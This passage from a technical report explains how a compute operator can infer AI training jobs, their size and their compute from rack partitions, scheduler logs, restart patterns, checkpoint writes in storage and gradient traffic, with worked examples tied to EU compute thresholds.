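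Even without byte counts, the partition settings show the largest group of GPUs that can communicate without using the fabric. An operator can divide a rack into groups of GPUs that can't reach each other over NVLink, and NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* notes that a partition can't extend beyond one domain. In a rack with four partitions of 18 GPUs each, the largest group is 18 GPUs, with a quarter of the rack's memory and speed.

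### Busy GPUs and a quiet network

To find jobs of this kind, the analyst can compare network traffic with a measure of GPU load. Power readings work well because the operator can take them from outside the customer's machines. If a rack draws close to full power for weeks while its 72 compute-fabric cards send almost nothing, it is doing work that fits inside the rack.

A workload whose traffic stays inside a rack could be training, inference or scientific computing. Even expert-parallel inference, which produces very heavy traffic between eight-GPU servers, can run over NVLink within a single rack. Lucid Computing's proposal to limit traffic out of each rack doesn't solve this problem, because it explicitly excludes from its scope any pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that fits in one rack.

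Records that show no traffic between racks can still put an upper limit on the size of any training run. Suppose a customer keeps eleven GB200 racks busy for 90 days and the records show no traffic between them. Together the racks could perform about 10^25 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, enough to reach the EU threshold if all the operations went into one model. But if the racks worked separately, no model received more than about 9.5 × 10^23 operations during those 90 days.

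This conclusion holds only if the records are complete for the whole period and include traffic through shared storage, because racks that synchronize rarely may exchange nothing for hours or days. It also depends on the size of the domain. For a single TPU 8t superpod, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^26 operations. That limit rules out very little, so the operator would need measurements from inside the superpod.

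## Reading the scheduler's records

A training job that stays inside one rack sends almost nothing over the fabric, but if the operator assigned the GPUs, the scheduler's log still has an entry for it. The entry gives the number of GPUs, the start and end times and how the job ended, but it usually doesn't identify the program. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched the records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster and could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, an inference program. The database stored GPU utilization and exit status but not the model, and the study didn't read users' job scripts for privacy reasons. An analyst therefore has to look at how jobs start, how large they are and how they restart.

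### Gang scheduling

The example job can't run on 255 of its 256 servers, because the replica missing a server couldn't finish a step and the other 63 replicas would wait for its gradients. Gang scheduling avoids this by starting a job only when all its servers are available. If two customers each request 256 servers when 400 are free, a scheduler that assigns servers one at a time might give 200 to each, and both jobs would wait for the rest. With gang scheduling, one job gets all 256 and the other stays in the queue.

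Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing, allocates all of a job's servers together. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes how Meta used it on two clusters with 24,000 A100 GPUs in total. If one part of a job failed, Slurm might have to reallocate the whole job.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, normally places pods (small groups of containers that share a machine) one at a time. *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36* (helayoty) explains that this suits services in which losing or delaying one pod doesn't affect the others, but not distributed training. To schedule pods as a group, operators had to use add-ons such as Volcano and Kueue, each with its own way of describing a group. Kubernetes (2025) announced the first built-in version of group scheduling in release 1.35, and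 Kubernetes (2026) moved it to beta in release 1.37 this September.

Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling* describes a scheduler that places no pods unless the whole group, or a minimum number, fits in the cluster. A sample record in Kubernetes (2026) gives the group's name, a minimum of four pods and the time at which the scheduler placed them. The name includes "training-job", which would be very helpful for identifying training, but customers can choose any name.

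An inference service can start copies of its model one at a time. If each copy fits on one server, a service with 256 copies works almost as well with 255, and it can add or remove copies as demand changes. Its log entries therefore tend to be for small allocations that start and end at different times.

Inference can require gang scheduling too, because a copy of a model that occupies several servers must start as a unit, so gang scheduling alone doesn't prove that a job is training. DeepSeek's decode units, for example, would each start as a gang of 18 servers, or 144 GPUs. The size of the gang is more informative. A single gang of 2,048 GPUs is about 14 times as large as one of those units and would be hard to explain as one copy of a model.

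The analyst should use the time when the scheduler placed the job, because its containers don't all become ready at once. Liu and colleagues found that most training tasks on Alibaba's platform took a couple of minutes to start all their containers, and that the slowest containers took up to 10 minutes. The platform also created about 2,000 containers a minute at peak hours, which meant that many unrelated containers started at the same time.

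### Job sizes and durations

Alibaba's platform has served about 5 million training tasks in three years. Liu and colleagues found that requests clustered at sizes such as 128, 512 and 1,024 GPUs. These sizes result from how engineers divide a model, because the number of GPUs is the product of the degrees of parallelism. Such sizes are weak evidence of training, though, because an inference service that rents whole eight-GPU servers will also use a multiple of eight.

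Most jobs on training clusters are short. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzed two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its figures can be compared with those from Meta, Alibaba and the Japanese cluster that Konishi and colleagues studied.

| Cluster | Period | Most jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Kalos cluster | March to August 2023 | Median run time of 2 minutes | Pretraining: 3.2% of jobs, 94% of GPU time |
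| Meta, two research clusters | 11 months in 2023 and 2024 | Over 90% smaller than one server | 256 GPUs or more: 66% and 52% of GPU time |
| SAKURAONE, 800 H100s | December 2024 to March 2025 | 77% on one server | 17 servers or more: 3.3% of jobs, 73% of GPU time |
| Alibaba | Published in 2025 | About half of containers lived under an hour | Tasks with 512 containers: median of 2.7 hours |

Multiplying each job's GPUs by its run time gives a much better idea of what a customer is doing than counting jobs. In the Shanghai cluster, evaluation jobs, which run a model on test questions (a form of inference), made up 92.9% of jobs but used only 0.8% of GPU time. An analyst who counted jobs would conclude that the cluster mostly did inference, even though pretraining used almost all of its GPU time.

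Long run times don't separate training from inference either, because a chatbot service may use its GPUs for as long as it has users. DeepSeek reported that its service used an average of about 1,800 GPUs over one day, nearly as many as the example job. At that rate, three months of service would take a similar amount of GPU time to the job. The published traces can't show how often an analyst would confuse the two, because they come from clusters used mainly for developing models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, served its models to users from a separate cluster.

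### How jobs end

Slurm records a final state for each job. On the larger of Meta's clusters, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed because the program returned an error, and 10% lost their GPUs to jobs with higher priority. Slurm marked only 0.1% as "node fail", which indicates a faulty server. Kokolis and colleagues also checked the servers' health records and attributed failures in 0.2% of jobs to hardware. Those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU run time, because large jobs are the most likely to include a faulty server.

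How long a job runs before it fails is a clue to the cause. In the Shanghai data, jobs with a type error (a common programming mistake) failed after a median of 18 seconds. NVLink errors interrupted jobs after an average of 14 hours, and those jobs used an average of 800 GPUs.

A job marked "cancelled" may still have been important. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of GPU time on SAKURAONE, where one team was continuing the pretraining of two models with about 70 billion parameters each and then fine-tuning them. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often set a high maximum number of steps and stop the job when the model no longer improves. An analyst who kept only completed jobs would have missed most of the training. An inference service has no final step, so its final status will often be "cancelled" too.

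### Why large runs restart often

Suppose each server fails independently at a constant rate of *r* failures a day. The probability that one server works for *t* days without failing is e^(−*rt*), and the probability that all *n* servers do so is e^(−*nrt*). If any failure stops the whole job, the mean time between interruptions is:

1/(*n* × *r*)

Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on the larger Meta cluster. At that rate, the example job's 256 servers would run for an average of 1/(256 × 0.0065) = 0.6 days, or 14 hours, between interruptions. A job with 16,384 GPUs has eight times as many servers and would average 1.8 hours between interruptions.

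Other clusters have been more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose pretraining had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Hardware caused 78% of them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table applies each rate to both job sizes, with eight GPUs per server.

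| Source of the rate | Interruptions per 1,000 server-days | Mean time between interruptions, 2,048 GPUs | Same, 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 6.5 | 14 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Llama 3, from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 3.8 | 25 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 2.3 | 40 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 | 41 hours | 5.1 hours |

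Tencent's failure rate was lower still. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports failures on 40% of days during a month of runs on 3,072 and 4,096 GPUs. If the failures were independent, they occurred about once every two days, which corresponds to once every three to four days for a job the size of the example.

Kokolis and colleagues found that the 1/*n* rule matched their data well for jobs of 4 to 512 servers, but their figure of 7.9 hours for 1,024-GPU jobs doesn't fit. The formula gives 29 hours, and they report about 10 hours for jobs four times as large. The rule may also be too optimistic for the largest jobs. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, but the rate from their smaller job would give 50 minutes.

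The failure rate on the larger Meta cluster also varied within a year, between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, so restart frequency is a poor way to estimate a job's size. It is more useful for checking whether a job of known size behaves like training. At the rates Meta and Tencent measured, the example job would have roughly 20 to 150 interruptions in 90 days. If the records showed 2,048 GPUs working as one job for 90 days without a restart, the job would be very unlikely to be ordinary synchronous training.

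An inference service on the same 256 servers would have about as many hardware failures, but each would normally stop only one copy of the model while the others kept answering requests. The clearest sign of training is therefore that all 256 servers repeatedly stop and restart together.

This test doesn't work for small jobs. A job on a single server would run for about five months between failures even at the highest rate in the table. *Flare* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 127 errors in 3,047 training jobs over three months on Ant Group's cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs. It also reports 135 slowdowns, which would appear in a scheduler's log only as longer run times, if at all.

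### Linking restarts into one run

The 90-day example job would probably appear in the log as dozens of entries, most lasting hours or days. Time limits can add breaks. Meta's research clusters stopped every job after seven days, so a 90-day run there would produce at least 13 entries even if nothing failed.

Kokolis and colleagues use the term "job run" for a set of jobs that belong to the same training task. A job run is easy to identify when Slurm automatically puts a failed job back in the queue, because the job keeps its number. When the customer submits a new job instead, the analyst can look for the same account, the same number of GPUs and a start soon after the previous job's end.

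The gap before a job restarts can vary a lot. After NVLink errors in the Shanghai data, the median time to restart was 12 seconds, but the average was 96 minutes. Developers usually restarted jobs by hand, sometimes at night. An analyst who accepted only gaps of less than 10 minutes might mistake one run for several.

A resumed job will often use almost the same machines as before. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps spare servers ready and replaces only machines suspected of being faulty. It sometimes replaces a whole pipeline group, such as eight machines in a 9,600-GPU job, because finding the one faulty machine would take longer. The overlap in machines is most useful as a clue on a large shared cluster. If a customer has reserved 260 servers, any job that needs 256 of them will use almost the same machines, whether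 or not it is a resumed job.

ByteDance keeps enough spare servers for 99% of days. At the Meta rates in the table, the same rule would give the example job three to five spares. In the records, these would appear as servers that the customer pays for but hardly uses until one replaces a failed machine. An inference service may also keep idle servers, but it would normally use them when demand rises.

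Many restarts are unrelated to hardware. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months, and 17% of these incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs had 28 runs in 10 days. Even the highest failure rate in the table would explain only about eight interruptions, so engineers' changes and software problems probably caused many of the others. Engineers also restart inference services to install new versions, but they usually update a few copies at a time so that users can keep working.

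Newer training systems leave fewer traces in the scheduler's log. When the code changes, ByteDance's system restarts the training program inside the existing containers. Because the containers never stop, the scheduler may have nothing to record. The restart takes about a minute, compared with 8 to 13 minutes for requeuing the whole job.

Salpekar and colleagues go further and let the other replicas continue while a failed one restarts. In their test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. The restarting replica may contain thousands of GPUs, so it would still look different from a typical copy of a model in an inference service. But an analyst looking for a restart of the whole job would not find one.

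### When the log shows one long reservation

These methods work only if the operator runs the scheduler. If a customer runs a private scheduler on rented servers, the operator's log contains only one reservation. A customer on a shared cluster can get a similar result by requesting one large job and running a private scheduler inside it.

SAKURAONE's Slurm log recorded frequent jobs on 17 to 32 servers from mid-January to early March 2025, and a growing number of jobs on 3 to 16 servers from mid-February. Konishi and colleagues link this change to the move from continued pretraining to fine-tuning. If the team had run its own scheduler on rented servers, the operator's log would have shown 100 servers in use for the whole period, but not the change in job sizes.

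A long reservation is weak evidence of what the workload is. Physical servers on Alibaba's platform stay in service for months to years, while most containers last less than 100 minutes. A reservation of several months could contain one pretraining run, thousands of short experiments, an inference service or a mixture.

The operator can get some of the missing information from network records. When a synchronous job fails, traffic stops on all its servers and resumes on nearly all of them after the restart. Wan and colleagues report that recovery at the scale of 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes with conventional methods, long enough to appear in port counters that the operator reads every five minutes. Their system took less than two minutes on average for most types of incident, so the operator would have to read the counters about every 30 seconds to catch the pause.

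Repair records can help confirm the cause of a pause in traffic. If traffic from all 256 servers stops whenever one of them fails, the servers are probably working on a single job. One pause proves little, since a storage failure or a network fault could stop an inference service in the same way. Over 90 days, however, the example job should have at least a dozen or so pauses to compare with the repair records.

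## Reading checkpoint writes in storage records

After each restart, the example job continues from its latest checkpoint, so it has to save checkpoints regularly. Each save normally appears in the storage records as a large burst of writes. Even a job that fits inside one rack has to save checkpoints, so storage records can reveal training that the fabric's switches don't record.

### What a checkpoint contains

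Weights alone aren't enough to resume training properly. Many large language models train with Adam, an update rule that keeps two running averages, called moments, for every parameter. The software usually also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register very small updates. For each parameter, a full checkpoint contains:

- the 16-bit weight: 2 bytes
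- the 32-bit master weight: 4 bytes
- two 32-bit moments: 8 bytes

This comes to 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the example job's 70 billion parameters takes up 980 GB, seven times the 140 GB of its 16-bit weights. The software doesn't save the gradients because it calculates new ones in every step.

The industry group MLCommons uses similar sizes in the checkpoint test of its MLPerf Storage benchmark: 105 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, 912 GB for 70 billion, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 15 TB for 1 trillion. The 912 GB figure is probably in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than ordinary ones, so it would equal 979 GB.

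Some software saves less by leaving out the 16-bit weights, which it can recreate from the master copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves them out of its figure of 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. With the 16-bit weights included, an update rule that keeps one running average instead of two would bring the total down to 10 bytes per parameter.

### How the machines share the writing

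All 64 replicas in the example job have the same weights, so the job only needs to save one copy. The number of replicas therefore doesn't affect the size of the checkpoint, but the software determines how much each server writes.

Wan, Han and colleagues (2024) describe the checkpointing system ByteDance built in *ByteCheckpoint*. They found that existing systems had the first replica save all the model's weights. Suppose the example job did this and sharded its optimizer state (here the master weights and moments) across all the replicas. Each of the 256 servers would write 3.3 GB of optimizer state, and the first replica's four servers would each write another 35 GB of weights. ByteDance's system balances the load, so every server would write about 3.8 GB.

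A save also creates many files. In ByteDance's system, each GPU's process writes at least three, so the example job would create more than 6,000. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports that other common software also produces hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, each between a few megabytes and several gigabytes. An access log that lists individual files would show them appearing at about the same time.

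Many teams delete old checkpoints to save space. If the example job kept only the latest three, its storage use would rise by 980 GB with each save and fall again when the software deleted the oldest copy. But ByteDance keeps all its checkpoints and moves older ones to slower disks, so not every training job will show deletions.

Other machines often read a new checkpoint soon after the job writes it, because developers want to test the model as it improves. These reads help distinguish a checkpoint from an ordinary backup. Over six months, ByteDance's platform adapted checkpoints to a different parallelism layout 19,844 times for evaluation and 1,870 times to resume pretraining.

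### How often a job saves

Saving too often wastes time on writing, while saving too rarely means losing more work in each failure. If a save holds up training for δ seconds, the job saves every *T* seconds and the mean time between failures is *M*, the fraction of time lost is approximately:

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The second term assumes that a failure happens halfway through an interval on average. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the Young-Daly rule:

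*T* = √(2 × δ × *M*)

At Llama 3's failure rate, the example job would run for about 25 hours, or 90,000 seconds, between failures. If each save delayed the job by 30 seconds, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 30 × 90,000) = 2,324 seconds, or 39 minutes.

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) points out that δ should include only the time training has to wait. Modern software copies the state to the server's ordinary memory, lets training continue and writes the copy to storage in the background. When ByteDance trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,400 GPUs, each save took 21 seconds but held up training for half a second. For a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, the figures were 51 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Kokolis and colleagues assumed a five-minute delay in their estimates for Meta's older clusters.

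| Delay per save | Best interval for the example job | Written per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 5 minutes | 282 TB |
| 30 seconds | 39 minutes | 36 TB |
| 5 minutes | 2 hours | 12 TB |

The rule therefore gives only a rough idea of what to expect, even when the analyst knows the failure rate, and teams don't always follow it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same formula for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, and reports saving a checkpoint every 48 minutes. MLCommons instead recommends about 20 checkpoints between failures, which would be one every 75 minutes for the example job.

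MLCommons estimated from Llama 3's failure rate that a job on 16,000 accelerators would need 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that would mean writing about 820 TB a day. Meta's actual schedule may have been different.

Training software usually saves a checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, so the time between saves should be a whole multiple of the step time measured on the network. This is a useful check that the storage and network patterns come from the same job.

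### Finding 523 checkpoints in storage records

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows how well storage records can reveal checkpoint writes. Lablup, a Korean software company, helped run a cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs. The AI company Upstage used 60 of the servers to train Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. Lablup read the storage counters every 30 seconds and counted a checkpoint save whenever the servers together wrote more than 20 GB a second.

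The method found 523 checkpoints in 55 days. During the main phase of pretraining, the median interval between them was 2 hours 13 minutes, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes. Multiplying the number of saves in each phase by that phase's median interval gives a total of about 1,190 hours of training. The training logs show 1,294 hours, so the method probably missed few saves.

The checkpoint interval rose to 3 hours 19 minutes when Upstage began training on longer sequences, which made each step slower. It fell to 82 minutes in the last phase. Lablup estimated that each save paused training for 18 to 32 seconds and that failures occurred every 56 hours on average. The Young-Daly rule would have given an interval of 45 minutes for the main phase, a third of the actual one.

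Each checkpoint was about 1,295 GB. At 12 to 14 bytes per parameter, this suggests a model with 93 to 108 billion parameters, which is close to the correct figure. Of the servers, 48 wrote about 26 GB each and the other 12 about 2 GB each, so a test that required all servers to write the same amount would have failed here.

The checkpoints totaled about 680 TB, and the storage system's contents grew by about 510 TB, so Upstage apparently kept most of them.

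Lablup's threshold would not work with coarser records. Averaged over five minutes, one of these saves would appear as only 4.3 GB a second. Faster storage doesn't help, because it shortens the burst without adding to its volume. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that the fastest system in the September 2026 results wrote a checkpoint for a 1.25-trillion-parameter model in 17.7 seconds. That system could write the example job's checkpoint in about one second, but one-minute readings would show an average of 16 GB a second. The analyst should therefore add up the bytes written above the usual level instead of looking for a high speed.

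Other customers' writes can make the cycle harder to find. In *Capturing Periodic I/O Using Frequency Techniques* (2023), Tarraf, Bandet and colleagues apply a Fourier transform to the bandwidth record and test whether any frequency's power is at least three standard deviations above the average. If more than two frequencies pass with similar strength, they normally conclude that the writes are not periodic. The mean error in their experiments was below 11%. For a training job, it would make sense to analyze each stretch between restarts separately, since a restart shifts the timing of later saves.

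Large write bursts without a regular cycle may come from something other than checkpoints. In *PRISM*, Kumar, Prativadi and colleagues (2026) studied 90 days of storage records from three Meta research clusters, each with more than 8,000 GPUs. Reads dominated overall, but at times writes nearly equalled them, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to people importing datasets while jobs saved checkpoints. An import can be as large as a checkpoint, but there is no reason to expect it to recur every 39 minutes at the same size.

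### Inference and fine-tuning

An inference server loads the model's weights when it starts but doesn't change them. If it writes only logs and users' files, its storage records look nothing like those of the example job.

However, services that store KV caches on disk can write more than a training job. *Gandalf* (Irawan, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two one-day records of Claude Code use and estimates that serving this demand with two other models would generate 81 to 240 TB of KV cache a day. The example training job writes 36 TB a day if it saves every 39 minutes. Storage vendors now treat KV caching as a separate workload, and StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results* reports that the benchmark now includes a test of reading and writing KV caches.

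The daily total is therefore a poor test, but the two kinds of writes differ in timing. KV cache writes follow users' requests, so they should be spread over the day and vary from server to server. Checkpoint writes begin on many servers at once. The volume of KV cache writes may also fall, because they wear out solid-state drives in months, which gives operators a strong reason to reduce them. Irawan and colleagues' method makes the drives last about seven times as long.

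Fine-tuning that updates all the weights produces checkpoints as large as those from pretraining. But many customers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA adds *r* × (*m* + *n*) parameters, where *r* is a small number called the rank. With a rank of 16 on the attention matrices of a model like Llama 3 70B, LoRA adds about 66 million parameters. At 14 bytes each, the checkpoint is 0.9 GB, about a thousandth the size of the example job's, and would be easy to miss among other writes.

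### Checkpoints in other machines' memory

Storage is slower than the links between servers, so some systems keep recent checkpoints in memory. Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance's training infrastructure copies each GPU's share of the training state to another machine. In their tests, saving at every step slowed training by less than 1%.

These copies don't appear in storage records and are hard to see on the network. If the example job sent one copy of its 980 GB in every step, each GPU would send 0.48 GB on top of 17 GB of pipeline and gradient traffic. ByteDance's system also breaks the copies into small pieces and sends them between other transfers. The destination is still a clue, because each GPU sends its copy to a machine outside its parallelism groups, which gives every network card a partner that the job's layout doesn't require.

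Jobs that save checkpoints in memory usually still write them to storage, but less often. *FFTrainer* (2025) describes a system that saves to memory at every step and to storage at long intervals, such as every 500 steps. For the example job, that would be every 83 minutes. *TierCheck* (2026) also keeps copies in memory, on a neighbouring server, and uses remote storage as a fallback in case a whole rack fails.

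Cloud customers can now buy a similar service. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) describes a system in which a replacement server gets the training state from healthy servers after a failure. In the example job, the replacement could receive up to 245 GB, a quarter of the full state, in a single transfer. An analyst could look for this transfer when the repair records show a replacement.

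### Slow writes, local disks and outside storage

Software that writes in the background can spread a save over a longer period. If the example job took the full 39 minutes to write each checkpoint, its servers would together write a steady 0.4 GB a second, and the bandwidth record would show no cycle. An access log could still show thousands of files appearing in each interval, with the same sizes as those in the previous interval.

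Access logs are also more dependable here than customer-side records. Gossman and colleagues note that Darshan, a common tool for recording a program's file access, logs when the program requests a background write but not when the write finishes.

Checkpoints on disks inside the rented servers don't appear in the operator's storage records either. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning job that saves this way, even though the checkpoint will be lost if the server has to be replaced. Solid-state drives count the total bytes written to them, so an operator with access to that counter could compare readings over time. Otherwise, the only sign might come at the end, when the customer copies the finished model elsewhere.

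A customer can also send checkpoints to another company's storage. The operator then has no file records, but port counters on the external network would show 980 GB leaving at regular intervals. Encryption hides the contents without changing the volume much. A slow external connection would have the same effect as slow writing. At 100 gigabits a second, each checkpoint would take at least 78 seconds to send.

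### Simulations that save checkpoints

Regular bursts of writes from many machines may be unrelated to AI. Weather models and other large simulations save their state for the same reason training jobs do, and Tarraf and colleagues developed their method for such simulations.

File sizes help somewhat in telling simulations from language model software. According to Gossman and colleagues, simulations tend to write large continuous blocks of data or combine smaller pieces into one file per process. Language model software writes many more files of widely varying sizes. This difference may not last, because Gossman and colleagues found that combining the files makes saving a model several times faster, and they recommend that developers do so.

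Network traffic between saves is a better check. Training jobs and simulations may both exchange data in every step, but in the example training job each GPU should send 8.6 GB to its counterparts in other replicas every ten seconds. That figure and the 980 GB checkpoint both follow from the model's 70 billion parameters, and a simulation would match both only by coincidence.

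## Estimating model size and training compute

Once an analyst has concluded that 2,048 GPUs are training a single model, the same records can help estimate how much computation the run has used, how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it has processed. The computation estimate is the easiest because it requires only billing data and the chip's data sheet. The other two estimates depend on guesses about the customer's software.

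### Compute from GPU-hours

The hardware-based method in the European Commission's guidelines multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of GPUs × peak rate × utilization × time

Utilization here means model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation. The operator knows how many GPUs the customer had and for how long, and the data sheet gives an H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. The analyst has to assume the MFU. At 40%, 30 days of the example job come to:

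2,048 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.1 × 10^24 operations

The job's real MFU is just under 35%, so the correct figure is 1.8 × 10^24 and the estimate is about 15% too high.

The same formula gives the hardware needed to reach a threshold. At 40% utilization, a customer would need about 32,500 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. The example job would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after 143 days.

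Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate a theoretical compute budget. It is an upper limit for any one job, because the customer can divide the budget among several. They recommend that providers estimate the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer could split a model's training between two providers. The total at each might then stay below the threshold, but the rate would still show that the customer was able to reach the threshold.

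Interruptions make little difference. At Llama 3's failure rate, the example job would stop about 29 times in 30 days. If each stop led to half an hour of waiting and repeated work, the job would lose 2% of its time.

### How much of the peak rate training uses

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, says MFU for language models typically ranges from 20% to 60%. Recent large runs on H100-class chips mostly fall in the lower half of that range. The table compares these runs with the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second.

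| Run | MFU | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 38–43% | Reported by Meta |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 32% | Calculated from total operations and GPU-hours |
| Qwen3-235B, NVIDIA benchmark | 32% | Calculated from measured speed |
| LLaDA, a diffusion language model | 24% | Calculated from model size, tokens and GPU-hours |

The Llama figure comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and the LLaDA figure comes from *BYOD* (2026). *BYOD* shows that a standard assumption of 40% hardware utilization can underestimate GPU-hours. At that utilization, training LLaDA should have taken about 77,500 GPU-hours, but its developers reported 130,000.

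Apertus is the closest real counterpart to the example job, since it is a dense model of the same size. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training at 6.74 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens, and the main run at about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and other downtime. With overheads included, the developers estimated that the run would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Using that larger figure lowers utilization from 32% to 21%, so an operator who assumed 40% utilization for the whole reservation would overestimate the compute by a factor of 1.9. It is better to count only the hours when the job was running, using the scheduler's log or gaps in network traffic.

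The "GPU utilization" reported by monitoring software is usually the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all. It can be close to 100% while MFU is 35%, so it can't be used in place of MFU. Counting operations on the chip is more accurate, but the count may include recomputation, which the Commission's guidelines exclude. Li and colleagues count eight operations per parameter per token for training with full recomputation and six without it, so a raw count could be a third too high.

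The MFU doesn't matter if a training run would fall below the compute threshold even at 100% utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes how a developer used the hardware-based method to check its model against the EU rules. All stages of training took about 250,000 GPU-hours on A100s, which each peak at 312 trillion operations a second. At 100% utilization, that would be 2.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 3% of the 10^25 threshold.

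### Lower-precision arithmetic

Many chips can do twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and some can double the rate again in 4-bit. The Commission counts operations the same way at every precision, so a job that actually achieves the doubled rate uses twice as much compute in the same time. The operator usually can't tell which format the customer is using.

Lower-precision arithmetic speeds up real jobs much less than data sheets suggest. A GB200 peaks at 2.5 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 5 quadrillion in 8-bit and, according to *LatentMoE* (2026), 10 quadrillion in 4-bit. But *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on these chips, each GPU performed 857 trillion useful operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,048 trillion in 8-bit, a gain of only 22%.

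The same model reached 368 trillion operations a second per H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 19% of the chip's 8-bit peak or 37% of its 16-bit peak. An analyst who assumed 40% of the peak would have estimated more than twice the real speed using the correct 8-bit peak, but only 8% too much using the wrong 16-bit one. Measured speeds for a similar model on the same chip are therefore a better starting point than a fixed percentage of the peak. NVIDIA's benchmarks force tokens to be spread evenly over the experts, so ordinary runs may be somewhat slower.

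### Parameters from gradient traffic

The volume of a gradient synchronization depends on the number of parameters, so an analyst can turn the all-reduce formula around:

parameters = bytes sent per GPU × GPUs per replica / (bytes per parameter × 2(*d* − 1)/*d*)

In the example job, each GPU sends 8.6 GB in each synchronization, the recovered layout has 32 GPUs per replica, and there are *d* = 64 replicas. With two bytes per parameter, the result is:

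8.6 GB × 32 / (2 × 1.97) = 70 billion parameters

The analyst first has to subtract the pipeline transfers, which would otherwise double the estimate for a GPU in a middle stage. Packet headers also add to the byte count. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the data a program sends from the resulting traffic, which is often a few percent larger.

Assumptions about the software matter much more. The table gives several explanations for the same 8.6 GB, each with a different model size.

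| What the software sends | Implied parameters |
|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients, which the switches add up | 138 billion |
| 16-bit gradients by ordinary all-reduce | 70 billion |
| 32-bit gradients, then updated 16-bit weights | 47 billion |
| 16-bit gradients and weights, with full weight sharding | 47 billion |
| 32-bit gradients by ordinary all-reduce | 35 billion |
| 32-bit gradients and weights, with full weight sharding | 23 billion |

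The operator can often rule out some of these. It knows whether its switches can add up gradients, so it knows whether the first row applies. Full weight sharding spreads the traffic over the whole step instead of leaving one burst at the end. If the software sends 32-bit gradients and then 16-bit weights, the first phase of the exchange carries twice as much data as the second. In an ordinary all-reduce, 16-bit and 32-bit gradients are harder to tell apart because they differ only in traffic volume.

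Gradient accumulation (summing gradients over several micro-batches) doesn't change the size of an ordinary burst. The example job would send 8.6 GB whether each replica processed one sequence per step or 32. With full weight sharding, however, the software may exchange weights and gradients for every micro-batch. An analyst who counted the traffic from four micro-batches as one synchronization would then get an estimate four times too high.

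Every figure in the table would also double if the recovered layout had 64 GPUs per replica instead of 32.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculation is much less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, because the experts and the shared weights synchronize across different groups of GPUs. For example, NVIDIA's H100 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 used 1,024 GPUs with eight pipeline stages. The shared weights had tensor parallelism of 2, so each copy spanned 16 GPUs and there were 64 copies. The experts had expert parallelism of 64, so each copy spanned 512 GPUs and there were only two.

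About 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are in the experts. With 16-bit gradients and ordinary all-reduces, each GPU would send about 2.6 GB for its experts and 4.2 GB for its shared weights, or 6.7 GB in total. An analyst who assumed the model was dense would estimate 27 billion parameters with 16 GPUs per replica, or 1.7 trillion with 512.

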